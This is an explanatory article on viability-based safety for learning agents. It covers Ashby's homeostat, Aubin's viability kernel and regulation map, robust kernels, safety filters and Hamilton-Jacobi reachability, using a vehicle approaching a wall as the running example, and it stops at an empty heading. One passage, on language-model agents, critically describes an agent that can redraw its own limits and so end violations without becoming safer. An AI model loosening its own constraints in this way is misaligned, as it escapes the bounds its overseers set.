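# Viability-based safety for learning agents: survivable bounds, constrained control and room to change

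## Survivable bounds and systems that learn

Viability-based safety is an approach to building systems that act on their surroundings and learn from experience. The designer specifies constraints the system must never violate, works out which states allow it to keep satisfying them, and keeps it in those states. As long as it stays there, the system may pursue its task and continue learning in any way. The approach applies to anything whose state changes over time under partial control, including animals, thermostats, aircraft, robots and, in recent work, programs built on language models.

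Part of the idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Working in that field, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a system's survival as keeping a few quantities within limits. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later made this idea rigorous in viability theory. Control engineers reached much the same idea while trying to stop machines from crashing, and most of the working vocabulary comes from them.

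### States, actions and failure

The state of a system is its condition at a moment. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, writes the state of a mobile robot as a list of quantities such as position, heading and velocity. An action is something the agent can do at that moment, for instance command an acceleration or a rate of steering. Motors and brakes have limits, so the set of available actions has limits too. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A disturbance also moves the system, but the agent does not choose it: a gust of wind is one, and so is the decision of another driver. If x is the state, u the action and w the disturbance at step k, the dynamics of the system are a function F that gives the next state:

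x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

Derajić defines what counts as safe with a function c(x) that is zero or more when the state is acceptable and negative when it is not. The acceptable states form the constraint set, K, and the rest form the failure set. For a robot among obstacles, c can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. When c(x) = 0, the robot is exactly at the margin but has not touched anything.

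*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) allows any choice of failure set, which makes the theory general but leaves the designer fully responsible for choosing well. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) adds that failure is absorbing, meaning that a system that enters the failure set never leaves it. This fits a crash or a death, and it means that later success cannot make up for an earlier failure.

Reinforcement learning is a common way for an artificial agent to change its policy from experience. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and it seeks the policy with the greatest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In a simple version, the agent estimates the total reward that will follow each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves that pair's estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the new state. It then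 shifts its policy towards actions with higher estimates. Its estimate for an action it has never taken is little more than a guess, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best. An agent with no other source of knowledge about a cliff can discover it only by going over the edge, and if that failure is absorbing, the agent cannot recover from it.

### Ashby's essential variables

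Animals also learn, and most survive the process. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a mechanical nervous system can improve its behaviour. To do this, he needed a definition of survival that did not refer to purposes. Survival could not simply mean that matter and energy persist, because they also persist when a horse dies, and a live horse is clearly different from a dead one.

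Ashby proposed that each species has certain variables, which he called essential variables, that must stay within physiological limits for the animal to remain alive. A drop in a man's systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him, while a change in his hair length from four inches to one is trivial. Essential variables are also linked, so a large change in one sooner or later leads to large changes in the rest. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops, its body cools to room temperature, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An observer can find these variables by experiment, starting members of the species from many different conditions and seeing which large displacements fade away and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Ashby admitted that the division between essential and other variables was not sharp, and he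 asked only for a rough order of importance.

A system survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. Ashby's first worked example is blood glucose. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm begins. As the level falls towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and appetite rises. As the level rises, insulin makes the liver take glucose out of the blood, and above the upper limit the kidneys excrete it.

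Ashby applied the same definition to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire grows or dies down. Ashby stressed that holding a few variables steady may require vigorous activity in many others. To keep the water content of its blood within limits, a thirsty fish only has to swallow, but an antelope has to search, travel and find a way down to the river.

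### The homeostat

Glucose regulation is ordinary feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that reduces it, and the connections between the two stay the same. In the kitten, the connections themselves are wrong. Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester, to show how a machine could correct such a fault without help.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's deviation from the centre, and this current pushes their magnets. On its way into a unit, each current passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets how much of it gets through. With some settings, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there after a push, while with others they move away from the centre faster and faster.

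Ashby then made the settings change automatically. He gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions and wired to each position components whose values came from a published table of random numbers. Four such switches offered 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position. The switch kept stepping until the magnet came back within that limit, then stayed at the setting it had reached.

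Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes ultrastability as a second-order feedback loop that acts on the system's own regulatory mechanisms. In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) explains that the first loop handles everyday disturbances within fixed settings, while the second reorganises the system when something changes that those settings cannot handle. On his account, we can then say that the system has learned. He adds that the line between the loops depends on the timescale, since what counts as a fixed parameter over a minute may be a variable over a year.

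Records of Ashby's homeostat show that it could regain stability after a change, but that the settings it found were fitted only to the conditions at the time. In one run, Ashby let a single unit feed back into itself and then reversed the connection by hand, so that a correcting push became a disturbing one. The magnet swung out, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, the switch passed through three settings that failed before it reached one that worked. In another run, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine. The homeostat found settings that made it stable with the fibre in place, but it became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

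Ashby's comparison with an automatic pilot shows what the second loop adds. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round will increase a small roll until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also increase the roll at first. But as the roll grew, its settings would begin to change, and it would level the aircraft at the first suitable setting.

Here change serves survival, which makes the scheme attractive to anyone who wants a system to be both safe and able to learn. But the settings change late, only after a variable has crossed a limit. Ashby saw that in a living thing this limit must lie between the normal range and the extremes compatible with life, or the animal would die before it could alter anything. An ultrastable organism therefore has two boundaries. Crossing the inner one starts the search for new settings, crossing the outer one kills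 the organism, and only the room between them protects it during the search.

The mechanism does not determine how much room is enough. In trial and error as Ashby defines it, each new trial differs from the last without being any better, so any number of bad settings may come before a good one. Three failures in a row did the homeostat no harm because a magnet at the end of its swing still works, but three failures in an aircraft near the ground could cause a crash. There may also be no good setting to find. Ashby quotes the zoologist H. S. Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, in a stream of irritating particles. It bends aside, then reverses the current of water at its mouth, then contracts into its tube, where it is safe but cannot feed, and finally tears itself loose and swims away. Jennings concluded that a run of such changes will end in relief, "provided such a condition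 exists". Ashby wrote that having a stabilising mechanism "promotes, but does not guarantee, survival".

In Ashby's scheme, the species sets fixed limits, and learning changes only the behaviour that keeps the animal within them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts his idea of ultrastability to language-model agents that work through thousands of steps and may drift from their original goal, but it lets the limits change. It proposes a fast inner loop that keeps the agent within a region of acceptable goals, and a slow outer loop that redraws the region when violations persist. The outer loop may split the goal into parts or ask a human for clarification, which is sensible when the agent's task is badly stated. But treating the limits as changeable is a misreading of Ashby, and the difference matters a good deal for safety, because an agent that can move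 its own limits can end violations without becoming any safer.

### Keeping within a range and maximising a quantity

To survive, a system must keep every essential variable between its two limits at all times, and any value within those limits will do. A maximising system instead ranks states or outcomes by a single number, and a higher number is always better.

The conditions on the list cannot be traded against each other, since no surplus of glucose makes up for a blood pressure of 30. In a sum of rewards, by contrast, a large enough gain in one term can outweigh a loss in another. An agent whose variables are all in range also has no reason to push any of them further. Ashby's search stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation, while a reinforcement learner with a tolerable policy keeps looking for a better one. The contrast is not absolute, because a designer can write a range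 as a reward that is zero inside the limits and heavily negative outside them. An agent that maximises this reward has only one aim, to keep the variables within those limits.

The weakness of ranges is that they give an agent no guidance about what to do once it is inside them. Ashby himself asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He did not think the question easy, and rested his claim mainly on simpler creatures. Some writers would nonetheless build artificial intelligence on homeostasis, the process of keeping internal conditions steady. Sarosiek (2024), in *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence*, objects that present systems only optimise performance within predefined goals, though her argument is conceptual and concerns emotional intelligence more than safety. Viability-based safety uses ranges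 more modestly, to restrict where the agent may go, while a separate goal, often a reward to maximise, guides what it does there.

### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle driving straight towards a wall shows what such a restriction involves. Its state is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed towards it in metres per second. The action is an acceleration a. The driver, human or machine, can speed up, coast or brake, but the brakes can slow the vehicle by at most b metres per second each second, so a is never less than −b. Distance shrinks at the rate v, and speed changes at the rate a. The brakes can stop the vehicle but cannot send it backwards, so v never falls below zero. For now, there are no disturbances.

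Failure means hitting the wall while moving, so the failure set contains the states with d = 0 and v > 0. Every other state belongs to K, including the state where the vehicle is at rest touching the wall.

A vehicle 20 metres from the wall is in K whether it is moving at walking pace or at motorway speed. A driver built like the homeostat, with a trigger at 10 metres, would have its inner boundary inside the lethal one, as Ashby required, but might still act too late. *Safe Value Functions* makes the general point that forbidding entry into the failure set at each step is not enough, because a system that has not yet failed may already have no way to avoid failing. This raises the questions of which states in K are survivable, given what the brakes can do, and how much the agent may change while staying in those states. A driver that learns may start to brake later, approach faster or replace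 its first rule with a better one, and it has to try some of these changes with the wall in front of it.

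## The viability kernel: states from which survival is still possible

The viability kernel is the set of states in the constraint set K from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever. Suppose the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall and its brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second each second. It can stop in time from 28 metres per second but not from 29, so although both states are in K, only the slower one is in the kernel. An agent that knows the kernel can stay in K forever by choosing, at each step, an action that keeps it in the kernel.

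### Chance and necessity

Aubin came to this set from biology and economics. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) traces the theory to 1976 and an attempt to express mathematically the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became the condition x′(t) ∈ Φ(x(t)), where x′(t) is the velocity of the state (the rate and direction of its change) and Φ(x) is the set of velocities open to the system in state x. This condition is a differential inclusion. Unlike an ordinary differential equation, it may allow many velocities in each state, so a single starting state can have many futures. Necessity became the requirement that x(t) ∈ K at every time t. *Viability Theory* connects that requirement with the physiologist Claude Bernard's constant internal environment and with homeostasis, Walter Cannon's later name for the idea. Ashby's essential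 variables also fit if K is the set of states in which all of them are within their limits.

A differential inclusion can describe two situations. In the first, the system has several possible velocities because an agent chooses among actions. If f(x, u) is the velocity that action u produces in state x, and U(x) is the set of actions available there, then Φ(x) contains f(x, u) for every u in U(x). One future in which the system survives is then enough, because the agent can choose it. In the second, Φ(x) is large because the modeller does not know what drives the system. Aubin and Cellina (1982) also had this case in mind in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, for economies and biological populations whose controls are unknown or absent. If nobody can choose the future, one in which the system survives may not be the one that occurs. The theory therefore defines one kernel for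 states from which the system survives in at least one future, and another for states from which it survives in all of them.

### States that are acceptable, survivable or safe under any action

Leave disturbances aside for now, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows x under action u. La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, a paper on robot arms, define the kernel in discrete time in essentially this way:

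Viab(K) = {x(0) ∈ K : some actions u(0), u(1), u(2), … give x(k) ∈ K for every k ≥ 0}.

In continuous time the agent chooses an action u(t) at every moment, and a state belongs to the kernel if at least one resulting path x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0. Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, pairs this with the invariance kernel, Inv(K), the states from which every possible path stays in K. Provided that each state has at least one path leading from it, the sets are nested:

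Inv(K) ⊆ Viab(K) ⊆ K.

The viability kernel can be much larger than the invariance kernel. Suppose the driver can only coast or brake. A vehicle moving at one metre per second a kilometre from the wall is viable because the driver can stop, but it is outside the invariance kernel because a driver who coasts will eventually hit the wall. The invariance kernel contains only the states in which the vehicle is already at rest. If the driver also has an accelerator, the invariance kernel is empty. Requiring safety under every action would therefore rule out the vehicle altogether, whereas viability requires only that the driver has a safe action and takes it.

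The kernel is a controlled invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in the set. This is because each state in the kernel has a sequence of actions that lets the system survive. After the first action, the rest of the sequence does the same from the new state, so the new state is in the kernel too. The kernel is also the largest controlled invariant set inside K, because every state in such a set has a surviving future, and the kernel contains all such states. La Rocca and colleagues observe that a safety filter can use any controlled invariant set that is large enough, which helps when the kernel is too hard to compute. With a smaller set, however, the filter will forbid some states from which the agent could have survived.

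No path leads from a doomed state back into the kernel. If a state in K had an action leading into the kernel, survival would be possible from that state, so it would already be in the kernel. Once a vehicle has passed the last point at which it could stop, a better driver or a better-trained policy cannot save it. Only a change in the system itself could, such as stronger brakes or a wall that moves.

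The kernel may also be all of K, and then looking one step ahead is enough. If the kernel is empty, every policy eventually fails, and Aubin calls K a repeller. Learning cannot prevent that failure, so either the constraints or the machinery must change.

### Removing states that have no safe successor

A simulation cannot confirm that a state is viable, because the definition covers infinitely many steps. A path that has stayed in K for a thousand steps may leave at the next. The viability kernel algorithm, which Patrick Saint-Pierre devised, works with sets of states instead of individual paths. It begins with all of K and removes every state whose actions all lead outside. Some of the remaining states may have depended on a successor that has just gone, so the algorithm repeats the test on the smaller set:

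K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = {x ∈ Kₙ : F(x, u) ∈ Kₙ for some u ∈ U(x)}

After n rounds, the remaining states are exactly those from which the system can stay in K for n more steps. If K has finitely many states, some round eventually removes nothing. Every remaining state then has a successor among the remaining states. The system can stay in K forever by moving from one such successor to the next, so the remaining states form the kernel.

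*A Learnable Safety Measure* gives an example that can be worked by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship has five states, and it can either fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. State 5 is a crash, so the algorithm starts with K₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4}. All three actions from state 4 lead to the crash, so the first round removes it and leaves K₁ = {1, 2, 3}. From state 3, one action keeps the ship at 3, and the other two lead to 4 or 5. States 1 and 2 also have safe actions. The second round therefore removes nothing, so the kernel is {1, 2, 3}.

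State 4 is doomed, although the ship has not crashed there. In any system with finitely many states, a doomed state leads to failure in at most as many steps as there are doomed states. A longer path would visit some doomed state twice, and the system could then repeat that loop forever, which would make the state viable. The spaceship has only one doomed state, so it crashes one step after reaching it.

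State 3 is viable, but the ship can never return from it to 1 or 2. It has to repeat its one safe action forever, and a single mistake will destroy it. An engineer would much rather have the ship at 1, but the kernel includes both states because membership depends only on whether survival is possible, not on how much room for error or choice remains.

With infinitely many states, the algorithm may never finish. One example is a system with no actions, whose state x must stay between 0 and 1 and whose next state is 5x(1 − x). Any x between about 0.276 and 0.724 has a next state above 1, so the first round removes that middle interval. The second round removes two smaller intervals, whose points move into the first gap, and the number of new gaps doubles with every round. Aubin shows that the states left after all the rounds form a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval.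 If the algorithm stops early, almost all the states it leaves will eventually move outside the range from 0 to 1.

Aubin uses this system mainly to warn that a careless change from continuous to discrete time can destroy nearly all of the kernel. The differential equation x′ = 5x(1 − x), which looks like the system's continuous counterpart, keeps every state that starts between 0 and 1 inside that range. A proper approximation in small steps of length h, with next state x + 5hx(1 − x), does the same. The kernel therefore depends on how the system moves between decisions as well as on K.

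### The vehicle's kernel

The vehicle needs no algorithm. At full braking, it stops from speed v in v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres on the way. Gentler braking takes more distance. The vehicle can therefore avoid hitting the wall exactly when v²/(2b) ≤ d, so its kernel is the set of states with

v² ≤ 2bd.

At 50 metres, brakes with b = 8 m/s² give a speed limit of √800, or about 28.3 metres per second. With b = 4 m/s², the limit is 20 metres per second. Halving the braking strength lowers the limit by about 29 per cent, as does halving the distance to the wall.

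It helps to track the spare distance, s = d − v²/(2b), which is what would remain in front of the vehicle if the driver braked fully from now on. The vehicle is viable while s ≥ 0. Since d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate a, the spare distance changes at the rate

s′ = −v(1 + a/b).

The acceleration a is never below −b, so s′ is never positive. Full braking keeps the spare distance constant, and anything gentler permanently reduces it, just as the spaceship never climbs back from state 3. A learner testing how late it can brake therefore has a fixed amount of spare distance to use, though with a reverse gear it could regain some.

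### The regulation map

Aubin's theory also supplies a rule for staying in the kernel. The regulation map lists, for each state x in the kernel, its viable actions:

R(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : F(x, u) ∈ Viab(K)}.

Aubin and colleagues describe the aim of the whole theory as providing such maps. At state 3 the spaceship has only one viable action. For the vehicle, suppose the driver chooses an acceleration every half second and holds it until the next choice. At 50 metres with b = 8, the driver can coast for half a second and stay in the kernel only if v²/16 + v/2 ≤ 50, which means a speed of at most about 24.6 metres per second. Between that speed and 28.3 the driver must brake at least a little, and at 28.3 full braking is the only viable action.

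In discrete time, an agent can pick any action on the list at each step and stay in K forever. Restricting the agent to the list therefore turns the viability kernel, where survival depended on choosing well, into an invariance kernel. Aubin proves that the regulation map is the largest rule with this property, since any action not on the list leads out of the kernel. The map thus forbids as little as any rule can while still guaranteeing survival everywhere in the kernel, which makes precise the idea of leaving an agent free inside its bounds. A learning algorithm can change its preferences among the listed actions as often as it likes, provided that K and the dynamics stay the same.

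The map does not rank the actions it contains, so the agent needs another way of choosing among them, such as a reward to maximise or Aubin's inertia principle, under which the agent keeps its current action until viability requires a change. An agent that starts inside the kernel but ignores the map can still leave K. Aubin warns that some systems will do so very quickly, especially those in which a tiny difference in the starting state grows fast.

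### Nagumo's condition

In continuous time, the condition applies to velocities instead of next states. At every point of the set, the system must have a velocity that does not point out of the set. Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem of this kind in 1942, and mathematicians forgot and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years, according to Aubin (1999) in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*.

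Stating it exactly requires a definition of "does not point out" that also works at corners and rough edges. Let dist(y, K) be the distance from a point y to the nearest point of K. A direction z is tangent to K at x if

lim inf dist(x + hz, K)/h = 0 as h shrinks to 0 from above.

This means that a short move from x along z, of duration h, may end outside K, but for some sequence of ever shorter moves, the distance from K shrinks faster than h. The set of all such directions is the contingent cone, T_K(x), which Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced independently in the 1930s. When x is in the interior of K, the cone contains every direction. When x is on a smooth boundary, it contains the directions that point inwards or run along the boundary.

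For a closed set K, meaning one that includes its own boundary, and a continuous velocity f(x), Nagumo's theorem is that a path starting at any point of K can stay in K for at least some time if and only if

f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

If f grows at most linearly with the size of x, the path can stay in K forever. For a system with actions, at least one of the available velocities f(x, u) must lie in the cone. Under some technical assumptions about the set of velocities, the viability kernel is the largest closed subset of K that meets this condition at each of its own points.

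If a path starts at x and stays in K, then f(x) is tangent to K, because the path's position after a short time h is in K and differs from x + hf(x) by an amount that shrinks faster than h. To prove the converse, Aubin modifies Euler's method, which approximates a path by short straight steps. Each step goes from x to x + hf(x), which may be slightly outside K, so he replaces that point with the nearest point of K and continues from there. Because f(x) is tangent, each correction is small compared with h. A fixed stretch of time contains about 1/h steps, so the total correction shrinks to zero as h does. The approximate paths then converge to a curve that obeys the original equation and, since K is closed, stays in K.

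On the edge of the vehicle's kernel, where s = 0, the condition is that s must not fall. Since s′ = −v(1 + a/b), a moving vehicle can satisfy this only with a = −b, which is the braking rule again. Its state then moves along the edge of the kernel until the vehicle stops at the wall. La Rocca and colleagues prove more generally, for smooth dynamics in discrete time, that a system on the kernel's edge cannot return to the interior before it reaches the edge of K itself.

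The requirement that the set be closed is easy to overlook, but without it the test can confirm survival only for the next instant. The vehicle's original K is not closed, because it leaves out the states with d = 0 and v > 0, which other states in K approach arbitrarily closely. At every state in K with d > 0, any velocity is tangent to K, because the vehicle has some time left before it hits the wall. At rest against the wall, it can stay there. The condition therefore holds throughout K, even though a vehicle one metre from the wall at motorway speed cannot avoid hitting it.

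Tangency can also be misleading. If the vehicle is at rest against the wall, at the corner of its kernel, and the driver presses the accelerator, a straight move at the state's velocity for a short time h misses the kernel by only about (ah)²/(2b), which shrinks faster than h. The velocity is therefore tangent, and the continuous-time regulation map lists acceleration as viable, even though holding it for any time at all pushes the vehicle into the wall. In discrete time, any choice from the list is guaranteed to be safe. Aubin notes that this guarantee need not carry over to continuous time, and it fails here. Engineers who build controllers usually rely on conditions with some margin, such as barrier functions and reachability values.

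### Disturbances and the robust kernel

So far the agent's action alone has decided what comes next. With a disturbance w from a set W of possible ones, the next state is F(x, u, w), and an action that is safe in still air may be fatal in a gust. The robust kernel is the largest subset R of K with this property:

for every x in R there is an action u in U(x) such that F(x, u, w) ∈ R for every w in W.

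Aubin calls the robust kernel the guaranteed or tychastic kernel. He calls the disturbances "tyches", meaning uncertainty that follows no statistical regularity. The definition contains no probabilities, so a once-in-a-century gust counts as much as a daily one if it lies in W, the set of disturbances considered, and a gust outside W does not count. If W contains a single disturbance, the robust kernel is the ordinary viability kernel. If the agent has only one action in each state, the robust kernel is an invariance kernel, because the disturbances alone determine the path.

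Suppose the vehicle's brakes deliver between 4 and 8 m/s², depending on the road surface. The robust kernel is then v² ≤ 8d, which limits speed to 20 m/s at 50 metres. At 25 m/s, the driver would survive on a dry road, but the robust kernel excludes that state because the road might not be dry. Adding worse surfaces to W strengthens the guarantee but requires the vehicle to drive more slowly. The designer has to set the limits of W by judgement about the world, because they cannot be derived mathematically.

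The agent chooses u before it knows w, but it sees the resulting state before it chooses again. Under disturbances, survival generally requires a policy that uses this information rather than a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose a car must stay within a metre of the centre of its lane. Each second, the wind pushes it up to half a metre to either side, and the driver can steer it back by up to a metre. Starting from the centre, a driver who cancels the current offset every second never strays more than half a metre. A plan fixed in advance cannot guarantee even the one-metre limit, because three seconds of wind may shift the car by 1.5 metres in either direction and the plan cannot depend on which.

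The backward iteration changes only slightly and now removes a state if, for every action, some disturbance in W leads out of the current set.

### Stability, goals and optimality

Engineers often want a system to be stable, meaning that it returns to a point of rest after a push. A stable system can still violate its constraints. A load swinging from a crane eventually settles directly below the hook, but it may smash a window on its first swing. If avoiding the window is a constraint, the load's path is not viable even though the load is stable. A system can also be viable without a point of rest, as a fixed-wing aircraft with unlimited fuel would be if it circled forever in a block of airspace. Aubin argues that whether a system is in equilibrium is independent of whether it respects its constraints. He thinks that words such as "balance" and Bernard's "constancy" have encouraged people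 to confuse the two.

Being able to survive is different from being able to reach a goal. Aubin's capture basin is the set of states from which a system can reach a target in finite time while staying in K until it arrives. In an example from *A Learnable Safety Measure*, obstacles block a walking robot's way to its target. The robot is viable because it can stay upright forever, but it will never reach the target. An aircraft with limited fuel can reach its target without being viable. If K contains the states in which it is airborne with fuel in reserve, the kernel is empty because every flight must end, but the aircraft can still reach a runway from many of those states. To handle such cases, Aubin defines a viability kernel with a target, in which a path has to stay in K forever or until it reaches the target.

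In practice the two problems often have the same answer, which is useful because finite paths are easier to compute than endless ones. La Rocca and colleagues assume that a robot arm is in a viable state exactly when it can reach some state of rest. They argue that this holds for most robot arms, which can generally stop and hold a position. The same assumption would be wrong for the circling aircraft, because it would classify every state as doomed.

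Aubin and Cellina contrasted viability theory with optimal control, which seeks the best future according to some measure. In their account, optimal control requires a decision-maker who knows the future perfectly and commits at the start to the best path. They thought biological evolution and economies meet none of these requirements, and that such systems merely take whatever opportunities keep them alive. This contrast is too sharp for present-day learning agents. A reinforcement learner does not know the future and can make a new choice in every state, but its objective is still to maximise reward.

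Maximising reward can still easily conflict with staying viable. Suppose the driver's reward is the vehicle's speed at each moment, with later rewards discounted, and the episode ends at the wall with no penalty. A driver who stays parked 50 metres from the wall remains viable but receives no reward. For a driver who starts there and moves, the undiscounted rewards add up to the distance covered, which is at most 50 metres. Discounting makes it best to cover that distance as fast as possible, so the optimal policy is to accelerate into the wall.

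The kernel can, however, be computed by optimisation. Coquelin, Martin and Munos (2007), in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Viability Problems*, show that it is the set of states with value zero in a related optimisation problem. In a simple version for a finite system, the agent receives a penalty of γⁿ if it first leaves K at step n, with γ between 0 and 1, and no penalty if it never leaves. An agent that minimises this penalty stays in K for as long as it can, and its lowest possible penalty is zero if and only if it starts in the kernel. Coquelin and colleagues used this connection to apply approximate dynamic programming methods to viability problems, including a four-variable model of anaerobic digestion, in which microbes break down organic matter without oxygen.

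### Why the computation grows so fast

Researchers were looking for approximations because the exact method requires so much computation. To run the viability kernel algorithm on a continuous system, one divides the range of each state variable into, say, 100 values and tests every combination. The vehicle has two variables, which give 10,000 grid points. A robot arm has two variables for each joint, a position and a velocity. Two joints give 100⁴, or a hundred million points, and three joints give 100⁶, or a trillion. An arm with six joints has twelve variables and 10²⁴ points. A computer that tested a billion points per second would take about 32 million years to test each of them once.

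A grid with N values for each of n variables has Nⁿ points, so the work grows exponentially with n. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for the vehicle and 4,096 for the six-joint arm. The computer also has to store the grid, and Aubin puts the practical limit at around four or five dimensions. Storing the regulation map takes even more memory, because it needs an entry for each combination of state and action. Simulating paths from each starting point uses less memory but much more time.

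A grid also introduces rounding, because the successor of a grid point usually falls between grid points. Aubin's scheme treats every grid point within a small tolerance of the true successor as a possible successor. Each round keeps a state if any of these points is still in the set, so the scheme errs towards calling doomed states viable. Rejecting viable states is the safer error, and one way to err in that direction is to treat the rounding as a disturbance and compute the robust kernel, which keeps a state only if all the nearby grid points are in the set. On a coarse grid this may remove some or even all of the safe states, and a finer grid requires more computation.

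Special structure can make the kernel easier to compute. La Rocca and colleagues mention one exception to the general difficulty, systems in which both the dynamics and the constraints are linear. For robot arms strong enough to hold themselves up against gravity in any position, they prove that if a state is viable, so is every state with the same position and proportionally slower joint velocities. The kernel therefore reduces to the greatest viable speed for each position and direction of movement, just as the vehicle's kernel reduces to one speed limit for each distance. Their method finds points on the edge of the kernel directly and trains a neural network to fit them. On systems with up to six state variables, it was more than twice as accurate as the best earlier methods for the same computing time. Six variables describe an arm with three joints, but many industrial arms have six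 joints. All of these methods also need a known model of the dynamics, which an agent that has to learn about its surroundings does not have.

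## How constrained control keeps a system inside the bounds

The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set inside K, so it also appears in other fields under other names. *Compositional Abstraction-based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (2020), a paper on constructing controllers automatically, describes this set as the union of all controlled invariant sets inside K. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a paper on harvesting ecosystems, describes the kernel the same way in Aubin's terms. The 2020 paper also defines the equivalent of Aubin's regulation map, a "maximal safety controller" that permits every action that any safe controller permits.

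Computer scientists define the set using a game. The agent picks an action, its environment picks a disturbance, and the agent wins if the state stays in K forever. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. It is therefore the robust kernel, or the ordinary viability kernel if the environment never has a choice. *GenSys* (2021), a tool for solving such games, computes this region with essentially the viability kernel algorithm.

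The match depends on the order of moves in the game. In the robust kernel, the agent commits to an action before it sees the disturbance, and an agent that sees the disturbance first can sometimes survive from more states. The choice of K also matters. In an example from *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), an agent moves across a road while the environment pushes it with less force than the agent has. If the road is wide enough and only position counts, the agent can win from every interior point. If its velocity and acceleration must also stay within limits, it may lose from some states near the edge.

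Viability theory determines which states can still be saved. A control method has to choose and enforce an action at each moment. It usually works with a smaller set of states because the exact set is too hard to find. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. This means no algorithm can solve every case.

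Control systems usually enforce safety bounds with a safety filter, which sits between the controller and the machine. The filter lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action. The controller may be a person, an old program or a neural network still in training. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) treats the various filter designs as one family. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), separates three of them by how they represent the safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set explicitly, a barrier function describes it with a formula, and a predictive filter leaves it implicit and searches for a safe plan at every step.

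### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability turns the yes-or-no question of viability into a number. The number measures how close to failure the system will come if the agent does its best and the disturbance does its worst. Let c(x) again be the function that is negative exactly when the system has failed. The value V(x) is the lowest c that the system will meet from x onwards under this best and worst play. In discrete time, one can compute it in rounds:

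V₀(x) = c(x)

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of min over w of Vₙ(F(x, u, w)) }

The inner minimum finds the worst disturbance for each action, and the maximum then picks the action with the best worst-case value. The outer minimum keeps the current c(x) unless a lower value lies ahead. After n rounds, the states with Vₙ(x) ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the agent can stay in K for n steps. The procedure therefore removes states without safe successors and also gives each state a margin.

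In continuous time, the rounds become a partial differential equation. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, observe that in safety problems V often stops changing once the horizon is long enough, because by then the system has had time to get out of the way. The settled value function satisfies

min{ max over u of min over w of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, w), c(x) − V(x) } = 0.

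Here ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. So at each state, either V equals c, meaning the system will never be worse off than it is now, or the best control against the worst disturbance keeps V constant.

The sign of V shows whether the agent can survive from a given state. If V is positive, the agent can keep a positive margin forever. If V is zero, it can survive but has no margin to spare. If V is negative, the system has already failed or will fail whatever the agent does. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) states as a proposition that the viability kernel is the set where V ≥ 0.

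For the vehicle, c = d, where a negative d is the distance in metres by which the vehicle would overshoot the wall. The driver's best option is to brake fully, so the value function V is the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, with b = 8, V is 25 metres. If the road surface can reduce braking to 4 m/s², the worst case is that it always does, and V becomes d − v²/8. At the same distance and speed, V is then exactly zero.

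V also determines the safe action, which makes V rise fastest, or fall most slowly, under the worst disturbance. For the moving vehicle, this is always full braking, even a kilometre from the wall. A machine that always took the safe action would stay safe but do no useful work. Engineers therefore often let the task controller act freely while V is positive and switch to the safe action only at V = 0. This is called the least restrictive filter.

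Calculating V on a grid takes a lot of computation, as the previous section explained. Borquez and colleagues needed about 5.6 million grid points for a simulated blimp with four state variables. For a rocket with six, they instead trained a neural network to approximate V, which took about two hours.

### Barrier functions

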